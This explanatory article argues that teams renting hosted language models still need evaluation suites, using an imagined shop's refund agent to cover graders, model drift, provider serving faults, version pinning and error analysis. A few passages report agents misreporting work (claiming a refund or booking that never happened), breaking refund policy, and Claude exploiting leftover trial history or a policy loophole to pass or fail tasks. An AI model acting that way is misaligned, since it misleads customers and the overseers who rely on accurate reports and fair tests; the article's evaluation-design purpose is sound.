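# Why evaluation suites are valuable even when a team never trains a model

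## What is an evaluation suite, and who uses one without training?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step. The agent reads a request, calls software tools, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the job or hands it to a person. Many teams that build agents do not make the language model themselves. They rent a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, and their software sends it requests through an API, an interface between programs. The provider controls the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training means changing those weights, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

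An evaluation suite is a collection of test cases for an agent and the checks that determine whether the agent passed. A team runs the suite repeatedly to measure how well the agent does its job. Developers who train models depend on such suites, but it is less obvious whether one is worth building for a team that never trains a model.

### A refund agent and one of its tasks

An imaginary online shop has an agent that uses a hosted model to handle refunds by chat. Its rules are similar to those Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote for a simulated retailer in *τ-bench*. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the τ-bench rules. The shop's agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. It may refund a delivered item within 30 days, to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's account. Before changing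 any record, it must state the details and wait for an explicit yes. Refunds above $100 go to a human employee.

A task is one test case, with a defined input and a criterion for success. This is one of the shop's tasks in full:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting database | Today is 1 March. Order 4417 reached Dana Reyes on 17 February: a desk lamp ($64.00) and a kettle ($38.00), paid for with a Mastercard ending 2210. |
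| Customer's first message | "Hi, the lamp I bought doesn't suit the room. Can I send it back and have the money on my new Visa?" |
| Instructions for the simulated customer | Give your name and postcode if the agent asks. You prefer the Visa but will accept the old card. You are keeping the kettle. |
| Tools | `find_customer` and `get_order` read records; `issue_refund` and `hand_to_person` change them. |
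| Expected database | The lamp has the status "return requested". There is one refund of $64.00, to the Mastercard ending 2210. Every other record is as it was. |
| Outcome grader (code) | Does the final database match the expected one? |
| Identity grader (code) | Did `find_customer` succeed before the agent called `issue_refund`? |
| Consent grader (language model) | Did Dana explicitly agree to this refund, on this card, before the agent issued it? |
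| Explanation grader (language model) | Did the agent tell Dana why the money cannot go to the Visa? |

One attempt at the task is called a trial. The test software loads the starting database into a copy of the shop's systems, a second language model plays Dana, and the agent works until the conversation ends. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see the expected database, as in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows. The software keeps a trace, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the copied systems afterwards. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no booking. Likewise, the refund agent can tell Dana that her money is on its way when it has refunded nothing.

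A grader is the code, person or model that decides whether a trial succeeded. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge. Dana's task passes only if all four graders pass it, and the team runs several trials of the task because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a conversation from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer asks for the wrong card, as Dana did. The customer is returning a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard. The agent offers this and the customer accepts, although the policy forbids it. In the experiment, a separate layer of software intercepted the refund and made the model correct it. Without that layer, both parties could have left the conversation content while the shop's records were wrong. Someone skimming the messages might well miss the error, but comparing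 the final database with the expected one would always find it.

Graders differ in how much they check. Yao and colleagues score a trial as a product, *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages include the necessary information, such as the amount of a refund. They acknowledge that an agent that issues a return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still score 1. Dana's task includes a consent grader for that reason. For retail returns, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checks the action, its arguments, the order of steps, the reply, the final state and the absence of forbidden actions. A trial must pass every check that the task declares.

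Anthropic advises against grading an agent's route too strictly, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and a test that requires a fixed sequence of tool calls would fail them. For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to grade only the parts of the route that the shop's policy governs. The test would check that the agent verifies the customer's identity before issuing a refund, but not whether it looks up the order once or twice.

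An expected database also assumes that the policy gives a single right answer. Yao and colleagues rewrote their customer instructions until they were sure of this, running each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. *DRIP-R* (2026) instead collects return requests for which the policy has several defensible readings, with outcomes that include a full refund, a replacement, escalation and an abandoned chat. If the shop has never decided whether a customer may return a lamp after fitting a bulb in it, nobody can write the expected database for that case until someone at the shop decides.

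The shop's suite would hold many such tasks, including some where the agent should refuse or hand over the request, such as those involving a lamp that arrived in November, an order that belongs to someone else, or a $140 coat. Some of the tasks make up a regression suite, which tests for regressions, or losses of performance on tasks the agent used to do well. Nearly every trial in it should succeed, so a drop in the success rate means something has broken. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, and the team runs it to measure improvement. Shankar and Husain (2026), in *Evals for AI Engineers*, distinguish between using the results for absolute evaluation, to decide whether one configuration is good enough to ship, and for comparative evaluation, to decide which of several is best.

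### Product suites, public benchmarks and live traffic

A public benchmark is also a collection of tasks with graders, but one published so that anyone can compare models on the same tasks. The retail half of τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an invented shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its score measures how well a model follows that shop's policy and uses that shop's tools.

Husain and Shankar's *What are AI Evals?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The agent needs to select the correct order and wait for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, is little help in judging whether it does either, though Husain and Shankar think benchmark scores are useful for picking a promising model to start from. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses*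 (2025) makes the same distinction between "frontier evals", which its researchers use to measure models across domains, and "contextual evals", which are specific to one product or internal workflow.

Offline evaluation runs the agent on prepared tasks without real users. Dana is fictional, and somebody wrote down the correct refund before the conversation began. Online evaluation grades a sample of real sessions after deployment. Nobody has prepared an expected database for those sessions, so a grader must work out from the policy and the trace what should have happened. Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth among the weaknesses of monitoring live systems, along with the fact that problems reach users first. It also warns that offline suites can create false confidence when their tasks do not match what real users do. The two kinds of evaluation can share graders (the consent check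 would work on a real customer's session), but "suite" here means the offline collection.

### What a team controls when it trains nothing

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reduces an agent to three components: a model, tools and instructions. In practice a team that leaves the weights alone still has rather more to decide. For the refund agent the decisions are:

- which model answers, and whether a cheaper one handles simple steps such as sorting incoming messages
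- the model's settings, such as how long it may reason before replying
- the prompt, which holds the refund policy and the tone of voice
- the tools, including their descriptions and any checks inside them (`issue_refund` could itself reject a card that did not pay for the order)
- retrieval, meaning which documents the agent can look up and how it finds them
- the workflow, meaning the sequence of steps and whether code or the model determines it
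- the limits on the agent's authority, here the $100 ceiling and the duty to wait for a yes.

Apart from the model and its settings, most of this belongs to the agent harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Teams rely heavily on fixed workflows and human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the 20 interviewed teams with deployed agents had fixed the overall workflow in advance. In the paper's wider survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until the team has reason to trust the agent.

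A suite measures all of these parts together, so the score can change a lot while the model's weights stay fixed. hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model* reports an example from Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, multiplying the time limits by five raised a score from 46.3% to 60.97%. This is partly a warning about badly set tests, but it also means that a low score doesn't prove the model is at fault.

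### Who builds suites, and why people associate them with training

Most teams do not train models. Of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used off-the-shelf models without tuning. Only five of the 20 had built an evaluation suite, meaning a set of tasks with expected results. The other 15 relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which show different versions to different users and compare the results. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 17 had low confidence that a model update improved their product.

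Both samples are small and non-random, so the proportions are rough. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, who mostly use models through APIs and work on applications such as clinical documentation, personalised maths stories and chatbots for employees' questions. They have to judge a whole product, including its interface and retrieval, often with no dedicated staff or software for evaluation.

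Evaluation suites are associated with training because developers use their scores to guide it. A developer saves versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and scores on a suite help the developer choose which one to keep. Reinforcement learning uses scores more directly. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm uses the scores as rewards, shifting the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that the method uses the same set of graders as OpenAI's evals.

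The same task and grader can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or for producing worked examples to train on. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them with tasks and simulated workplaces. One employee of a supplier estimated that demand for reinforcement learning use was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking use.

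Yet a suite made for training would differ from one made for the refund agent. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because the algorithm learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%, but a regression suite consists almost entirely of tasks above that mark. Scoring would differ too. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends smooth scores over pass/fail ones because gradual differences guide the optimiser, but the shop has to decide whether to release a new prompt, which eventually requires a threshold.

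Commercial products are also separating evaluation from training. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which is already closed to new users, and retiring the graders that served both fine-tuning and evals. A team that keeps its tasks and expected results in its own files can move them to other software.

### The argument in three premises

Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, gave an early version of the case for suites outside training. His example was Lucy, an assistant for estate agents made by the software company Rechat, which had hundreds of small automated tests to run whenever someone altered a prompt or a piece of code. Rechat did fine-tune in the end, using data that the evaluation work had produced, but Husain's main claim was about speed of iteration, and he compared the payoff to that of ordinary software tests. Put generally, the argument has three premises:

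1. An agent's behaviour changes for reasons other than training.
2. Each such change calls for a decision, for instance to release, revert or switch models, and measurement can improve that decision.
3. Measuring beforehand costs less than learning the same thing from users.

If all three premises hold, an evaluation suite is worth having even for a team that never trains a model. The argument needs each of them. If behaviour did not change, one careful test before launch would be enough. If scores could not improve the decision, the team would have no use for them. If learning about problems from users' complaints did little enough harm, the team would do better to release the change and watch. Later sections test each premise.

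## What changes an agent when nobody trains it?

The shop never trains its model, yet its refund agent may handle the same request differently in June than it did in March. The change can come from four sources. For each, it matters whether anyone tells the team and whether ordinary error monitoring, which counts crashes, timeouts and failed requests, would reveal the change.

| Source of change | Example for the refund agent | Does anyone tell the team? | Would error monitoring show it? |
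|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own edits | Someone adds "keep replies short" to the prompt | The team knows of the edit, but not of its side effects | Only if the edit breaks code or a tool call |
| Documents and external systems | The order system starts giving prices in cents | Sometimes; often only another department knows | Only if a call fails outright |
| What users ask | In January, people try to return gifts that someone else bought | No | No |
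| The provider | New weights, lower numerical precision, different chips or a routing mistake | Sometimes, in a changelog | Rarely, because the requests still succeed |

### The team, its systems and its customers

Version control shows when the shop edited its prompt, but not how the edit changed the agent's behavior. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a prompt change that improves 90% of cases may cause regressions in the other 10%. The figures are illustrative. If the refund agent were told to keep replies short, for example, it might finish its chats sooner but stop explaining why Dana's money cannot go to her Visa. Model developers have the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of regressions in 2026 to changes in prompt, settings and context handling, not to changes in the model's weights.

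Other people often own the documents and connected systems an agent uses, and they may not know that the agent depends on them. Suppose the order system starts returning 6400 for Dana's lamp instead of 64.00. The agent reads this as $6,400, well above its $100 ceiling, and hands her to a human employee. Every call has succeeded, and the only symptom is a longer queue for the staff. Retrieval can also fail without an error. If the agent looks up the returns policy and finds last winter's holiday offer, it will write a fluent answer with the wrong deadline.

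Tools that the team rents can change too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 7 October 2026 describe a new restriction on the web-fetching tool in its managed agent service. To reduce the risk of data leaks, the tool now opens only addresses that have appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. An address that appears only in the agent's system prompt does not count. If a shop had put the address of its returns page only there, its agent could no longer open the page. The agent would receive an error and might carry on without the returns policy.

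Some changes affect only how much an agent costs to run. In July 2026, Claude Code sessions lost their cached context in an incident at LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models from many providers. The cause involved a feature that Claude Code's changelog didn't list. The only sign of the problem was the number of tokens read from the cache, which LiteLLM's tests and monitoring didn't measure.

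An offline suite detects such changes only if its test environment contains the part that changed. The shop runs its trials on a copy of its systems, and a copy made in March will keep showing the lamp's price in dollars until somebody refreshes it.

Changes in what users ask are even harder for a suite to detect, because its tasks stay the same. After Christmas, the shop hears from gift recipients who have no order number and whose names do not match the buyer's. The agent may treat each of them exactly as it would have in November, and the suite's score will not change, but a larger share of real conversations will end badly, which only live sessions can reveal.

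### Changes on the provider's side

Providers announce some of their changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 by improving its serving software, without changing the weights. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, and said that some uses might improve and that customers didn't need to do anything. A team can't tell from either entry whether its own agent behaves differently.

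A provider can alter a model's output without replacing the model. It may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, run them on other chips, or route a request to different servers. Each of these changes can slightly shift the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early study of drift, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with its openly announced June update. The share of programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so the result doesn't prove that the model had become worse at programming. But the marks were enough to break a product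 that ran the answers directly.

Chen and his co-authors knew that they were comparing two different versions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes behind a model name that stays the same. Some APIs return not only each token but also the logarithms of the highest token probabilities, known as log probabilities. A token with a 50% probability has a log probability of about −0.69. These values fluctuate from request to request even when nobody has changed anything, because a server processes each request in a batch with others and successive requests may reach different chips. The test therefore compares averages:

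1. Send the single letter "x" to the model, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. Repeat this *N* times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each token, average its log probability within each batch of responses. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result *S*.
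5. Pool the 2*N* responses, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, it should not matter which batch a response came from, and random splits will often give an *S* as large as the actual batches do.

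Suppose the probability of one of the model's two leading tokens falls from 50% to 40%, and the other's rises from 20% to 30%. The log probabilities move by 0.22 and 0.41, so *S* is about 0.31. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach that value, *p* is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on small open models they had deliberately altered. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and overall it did at least as well as repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

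They then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) For this they replaced the *p*-value with a stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 responses with the adjacent day's and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule ignores small shifts.

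The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so there were slightly fewer separate events. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks' rate was 2.2, while 19 OpenAI endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

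The test detects a change in the distribution of outputs, which is not necessarily a loss of quality. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. A new model could also be better than the old one. And because the prompt is the letter "x", the test cannot show whether the shop's agent still waits for a yes before refunding. A detected change is therefore only a reason to run the suite.

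It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, to zero, so the model should always choose the most probable token. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical fluctuations decide between them, so the same prompt can give either answer. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so only one of the answers still appears.

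Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent single-token prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found some on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They then watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so customers' code would have still used the old name.

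Both studies lean towards inexpensive open-weight models, often served by companies that did not develop them. A team that rents such a model can expect a change about once a year, and more often with some hosts. The tracking data give much less reason for concern about models rented directly from a large developer, although a fault that affects a small fraction of requests would barely change an average.

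### The Claude serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had three overlapping faults of that kind in August and September 2025. All three came from the infrastructure that serves its models, according to the company's account in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

**Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling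 out the fix on 18 September.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

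**Lost tokens.** To choose each token, the servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in a late August 2025 rewrite of the code, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it likely for some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It eventually switched to an exact method.

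Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. By late August, developers were widely sharing examples, and some suspected the company of throttling its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, and its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began. Error monitoring would have shown customers little, because a misrouted request still returned an answer.

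Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed from platform to platform. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one critic of this response, the commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of ordinary unit tests and by a plan that simply relied more on evals.

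A customer's suite might not have done much better. Suppose the shop had run 50 trials on Sonnet 4, and that trials were misrouted at the same rate as requests overall. The expected number of misrouted trials would have been 0.4 for most of August and eight in the worst hour, and not all of those would have failed. The rate also varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A suite should therefore call the model through the same service that the customers' requests use, since a clean result on Vertex AI would have been almost no evidence about Anthropic's own API.

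### What a pinned version guarantees

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a name that the provider can switch to a newer model. OpenAI, for example, regularly updates the model behind `chat-latest`. A forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI explaining in 2023 that it offers pinned versions because a new model may improve on most measures and still get worse at some tasks.

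A model's name may not show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot even though it has no date in its name. The similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. A team has to check its provider's rules, and even a fixed snapshot is available only until the provider retires it.

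Anthropic guarantees that the weights and configuration behind a pinned ID will not change. It does not guarantee this for the surrounding infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. The company sounded more certain in April 2024, when Anthropic's Jason Clinton answered complaints that Claude 3 had got worse by saying that the model file never changes and "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (Willison, 2024). Anthropic also once told developers that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The service still varied in August 2025, even though the weights may well have been identical throughout the month.

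Providers can also deliberately change the output of a pinned model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both already in use, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that identifies it as AI-generated. On Sonnet 4.6 the watermark may be missing when a developer changes the temperature or related settings, which suggests that it works through the choice of tokens. The watermark may not affect a refund agent, but a team can't know that just from having pinned the model.

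Pinning a model version is still worthwhile because it lets the team choose when to accept new weights and test them first. OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, classes changes in model behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, so customers should expect them. It recommends both pinning a version and building evals for the application.

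## How does a team build its first suite?

To build a suite for the refund agent, someone who knows the shop's returns policy first reads through what the agent has already done and notes where it went wrong. Practitioners call this error analysis. A team that starts by writing tests can only cover the failures it imagines. In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, published in Lenny's Newsletter, Husain and Shankar advise teams to always do error analysis before writing any evals.

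### Reading traces and counting failures

Suppose the agent has been live for a month. The shop could proceed like this:

1. Pick 100 sessions at random. Complaints are a good source of tasks, but they would distort the count, because customers mostly write in about severe problems.
2. Read each trace from the top, with the order records open beside it, and mark the session good or bad.
3. For each bad session, write a short note on the first thing that went wrong, then move on.
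4. Group the notes into a handful of categories and count them.
5. Estimate what each kind of failure costs, and turn the frequent and the costly ones into tasks.

The reader notes only the first failure in each chat because later ones often follow from it. If the agent miscalculates a deadline, it will refuse a valid return, the customer will get angry, and an employee will have to take over the chat. Counting that as three failures would make tone and handovers look like separate problems.

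Husain and Shankar use terms from qualitative social research for these steps. Writing the notes is "open coding", grouping them is "axial coding", and the point where further reading turns up nothing new is "theoretical saturation". They want a person to write the notes but allow a language model to help group them, and in their sample prompt they ask it for five or six categories. Husain advises reading as much as possible at first and sampling later.

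Here is what the shop might find, with invented figures. Of the 100 sessions, 20 were bad.

| First thing that went wrong | Sessions | Rough cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reason for refusing to use the customer's new card | 7 | $3 | $21 |
| Handed an easy case to an employee | 5 | $6 | $30 |
| Counted the 30 days from the order date and refused a valid return | 4 | $25 | $100 |
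| Issued the refund before the customer said yes | 2 | $40 | $80 |
| Refunded the whole order when the customer was returning one item | 1 | $38 | $38 |
| Quoted last winter's holiday deadline | 1 | $15 | $15 |

Missing explanations are the most common failure but among the least costly. The four wrongly refused returns cost about twice as much as the first two rows together. The costs are guesses, and a count of one or two is weak evidence of how common a failure is, but with even a crude estimate the shop would avoid spending its first week on missing explanations.

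Some of these problems need a repair more than a test. The shop can delete the holiday offer from the agent's documents, and if the prompt only says "30 days", it can add "from delivery". It would find these fixes in a day or two of reading, without building anything.

### Turning failures into tasks

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. In its experience, teams put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds of tasks. Early in an agent's development, changes tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect, though it will miss smaller effects. Besides traces, the guide recommends drawing tasks from the bug tracker, the support queue and whatever the developers already check by hand before a release.

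To test for the miscounted deadline, the shop copies the situation into a task and changes the customer's name. In the task, today is 1 March, and the customer ordered a rug on 20 January that arrived on 2 February. That is 40 days after the order but only 27 after delivery, so the agent should accept the return. A second task moves the delivery to 29 January, 31 days ago, so the agent should refuse. An agent that counts from the order date fails the first task, and one that always accepts fails the second.

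When Anthropic built evals for web search in its chat product, Claude.ai, it learned to test both when the agent should search and when it shouldn't. If every task calls for a search, a developer who tunes the prompt to raise the score can end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. The team therefore wrote some queries that need a search, such as the weather, and others that Claude should answer from what it knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval. Tests of the refund agent's $100 ceiling have the same problem. If the only handover tasks involve expensive coats, an agent that hands every customer to an employee will pass them all.

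A first suite for the shop might have 30 tasks. Twelve come from the failures in the table, two for each row. Eight are routine returns that the agent already handles well, and these will form the regression suite. Six more are tasks where the agent should refuse or hand over. The last four are cases the agent must never fail, such as one where a stranger who knows Dana's name and postcode asks for her refund on a gift card for another account.

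The never-fail cases need a different release rule. For most tasks, according to Husain, the acceptable pass rate is a product decision and need not be 100%. But if the agent sends Dana's money to a stranger in even one trial, the shop should hold the release, however high the average pass rate. A practitioner interviewed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) drew the same distinction between criteria "where you can be okay with failing" and those that "must absolutely pass".

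### Checking the tasks themselves

A task can be wrong too. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a trial. The agent must also be able to find out everything the graders require. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. If an agent fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task.

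The usual safeguard is a reference solution, a known good answer that passes every grader. For Dana's lamp, someone at the shop writes out a correct conversation in which the agent finds her account, explains that the money must go back to the Mastercard, gets her agreement, and refunds $64.00. If the graders fail this conversation, the fault is in the task or the graders.

Running a deliberately bad answer is just as useful. When the right response is to refuse, the expected database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes the outcome grader. Similarly, τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post about errors in a different benchmark. The shop can prevent a do-nothing agent from passing by adding a second grader to each refusal task that checks whether the agent told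 the customer why it refused.

Every trial should also start from a clean environment. If one trial leaves Dana's lamp marked "return requested", the next agent will find the return already under way and may do nothing. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some internal evals, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history that previous trials had left in a code repository.

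### Writing tasks before launch

A shop that hasn't launched its agent has no traces to read, but it can ask the employees who handle returns. *AlphaEval* built its 94 tasks from the needs of seven companies. The companies described those needs loosely and left some constraints unstated, so the researchers had to draw them out before writing anything a computer could run. At the shop, an employee might mention that customers who say "exchange" often mean "refund", which the written policy doesn't cover.

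A language model can then write varied test inputs. Rechat divided each feature of its assistant, Lucy, into scenarios. For the property search, the scenarios were requests that matched one listing, several listings or none. The same three scenarios could test how the refund agent finds an order. To test the feature that stores contacts, Rechat asked a model for 50 instructions an estate agent might give to create a contact, each paired with an instruction to look up that contact. The test ran each pair in order. If the lookup didn't return exactly one contact, something had gone wrong in creating it or finding it. Pairing the instructions meant that nobody had to write 50 expected answers by hand.

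A weakness of invented customers is that they tend to state their problem clearly and all at once. Husain suggests letting a small group of real users try the product early and using their messages to improve the synthetic ones.

### Choosing graders

The shop can use code, a language model or a person to grade each part of a trial. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, a language model where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to check the language model's grades.

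| Grader | Good for | Main weakness | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Amounts, dates, database records, forbidden text | Rejects valid answers that its author did not foresee | Did $64.00 go to the Mastercard ending 2210? |
| LLM judge | Explanations, tone, agreement expressed in ordinary language | Verdicts vary, and someone must check them against people's | Did the agent tell Dana why it could not use the Visa? |
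| Person | Disputed cases, and labels for testing a judge | Slow and expensive, and reviewers differ | Was it fair to refuse a lamp that had had a bulb in it? |

Code is better than people at some checks, and several of the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study trusted it over their own judgment on matters such as word counts. But a precise check can still test for the wrong thing. The practitioners were grading a program that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets, and all of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. Two of them received the same piece of code, which looked for the "#" character. It suited the one who wanted "#Nike" to become "Nike", but not the other, who wanted the program to leave out anything that had appeared as a hashtag.

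An LLM judge can give a score on a scale or a simple pass or fail. Scales are harder to trust. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from emergency medicine, in which GPT-4.1 rated the severity of patients' injuries from 1 to 4. It gave a 4 both to a child with no breathing or pulse and to a child who was breathing and making eye contact. Clinicians had rated the second child 2. A clinician couldn't tell from the scores why the model had treated the two alike. Husain prefers pass or fail because people find it easier to apply. Anthropic wants partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the customer and then fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The shop can have both if it keeps the results of Dana's four graders separate, so that it can see which part failed.

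Anthropic does not always follow its own advice against strictly grading the steps an agent takes. Its sample refund task, which the guide uses to illustrate the available graders, requires three specific tool calls to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of up to $100 and send a confirmation. *PRISM* (2026), a system for testing companies' chatbots, also checks the agent's steps, including its tool calls, routing decisions and use of required wording.

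Even when a team grades only the result, people can disagree about the grade. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better deal than the expected answer. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the user, but an airline might want to close the loophole and keep the failing grade.

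### Testing an LLM judge against people

The shop can test a judge on the 100 sessions that a person already marked good or bad. It runs the judge on those sessions and compares its verdicts with the person's.

The obvious measure is agreement, the share of sessions on which the judge and the person give the same verdict. It is misleading here because good sessions are so much more common. A "judge" that passes everything agrees with the person on all 80 good sessions and so scores 80%, without having caught a single failure. Two other measures avoid this:

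- The **share of failures caught** is the number of bad sessions that the judge fails, divided by the number of bad sessions.
- The **share of good sessions cleared** is the number of good sessions that the judge passes, divided by the number of good sessions.

| Judge | Failures caught | Good sessions cleared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 80% |
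| Lenient | 10 of 20 (50%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 88% |
| Strict | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 88% |

The lenient and strict judges have the same agreement, but the lenient one misses half the failures. The strict one fails 24 sessions, but 8 of those were fine, so an employee who reviews them wastes a third of that time.

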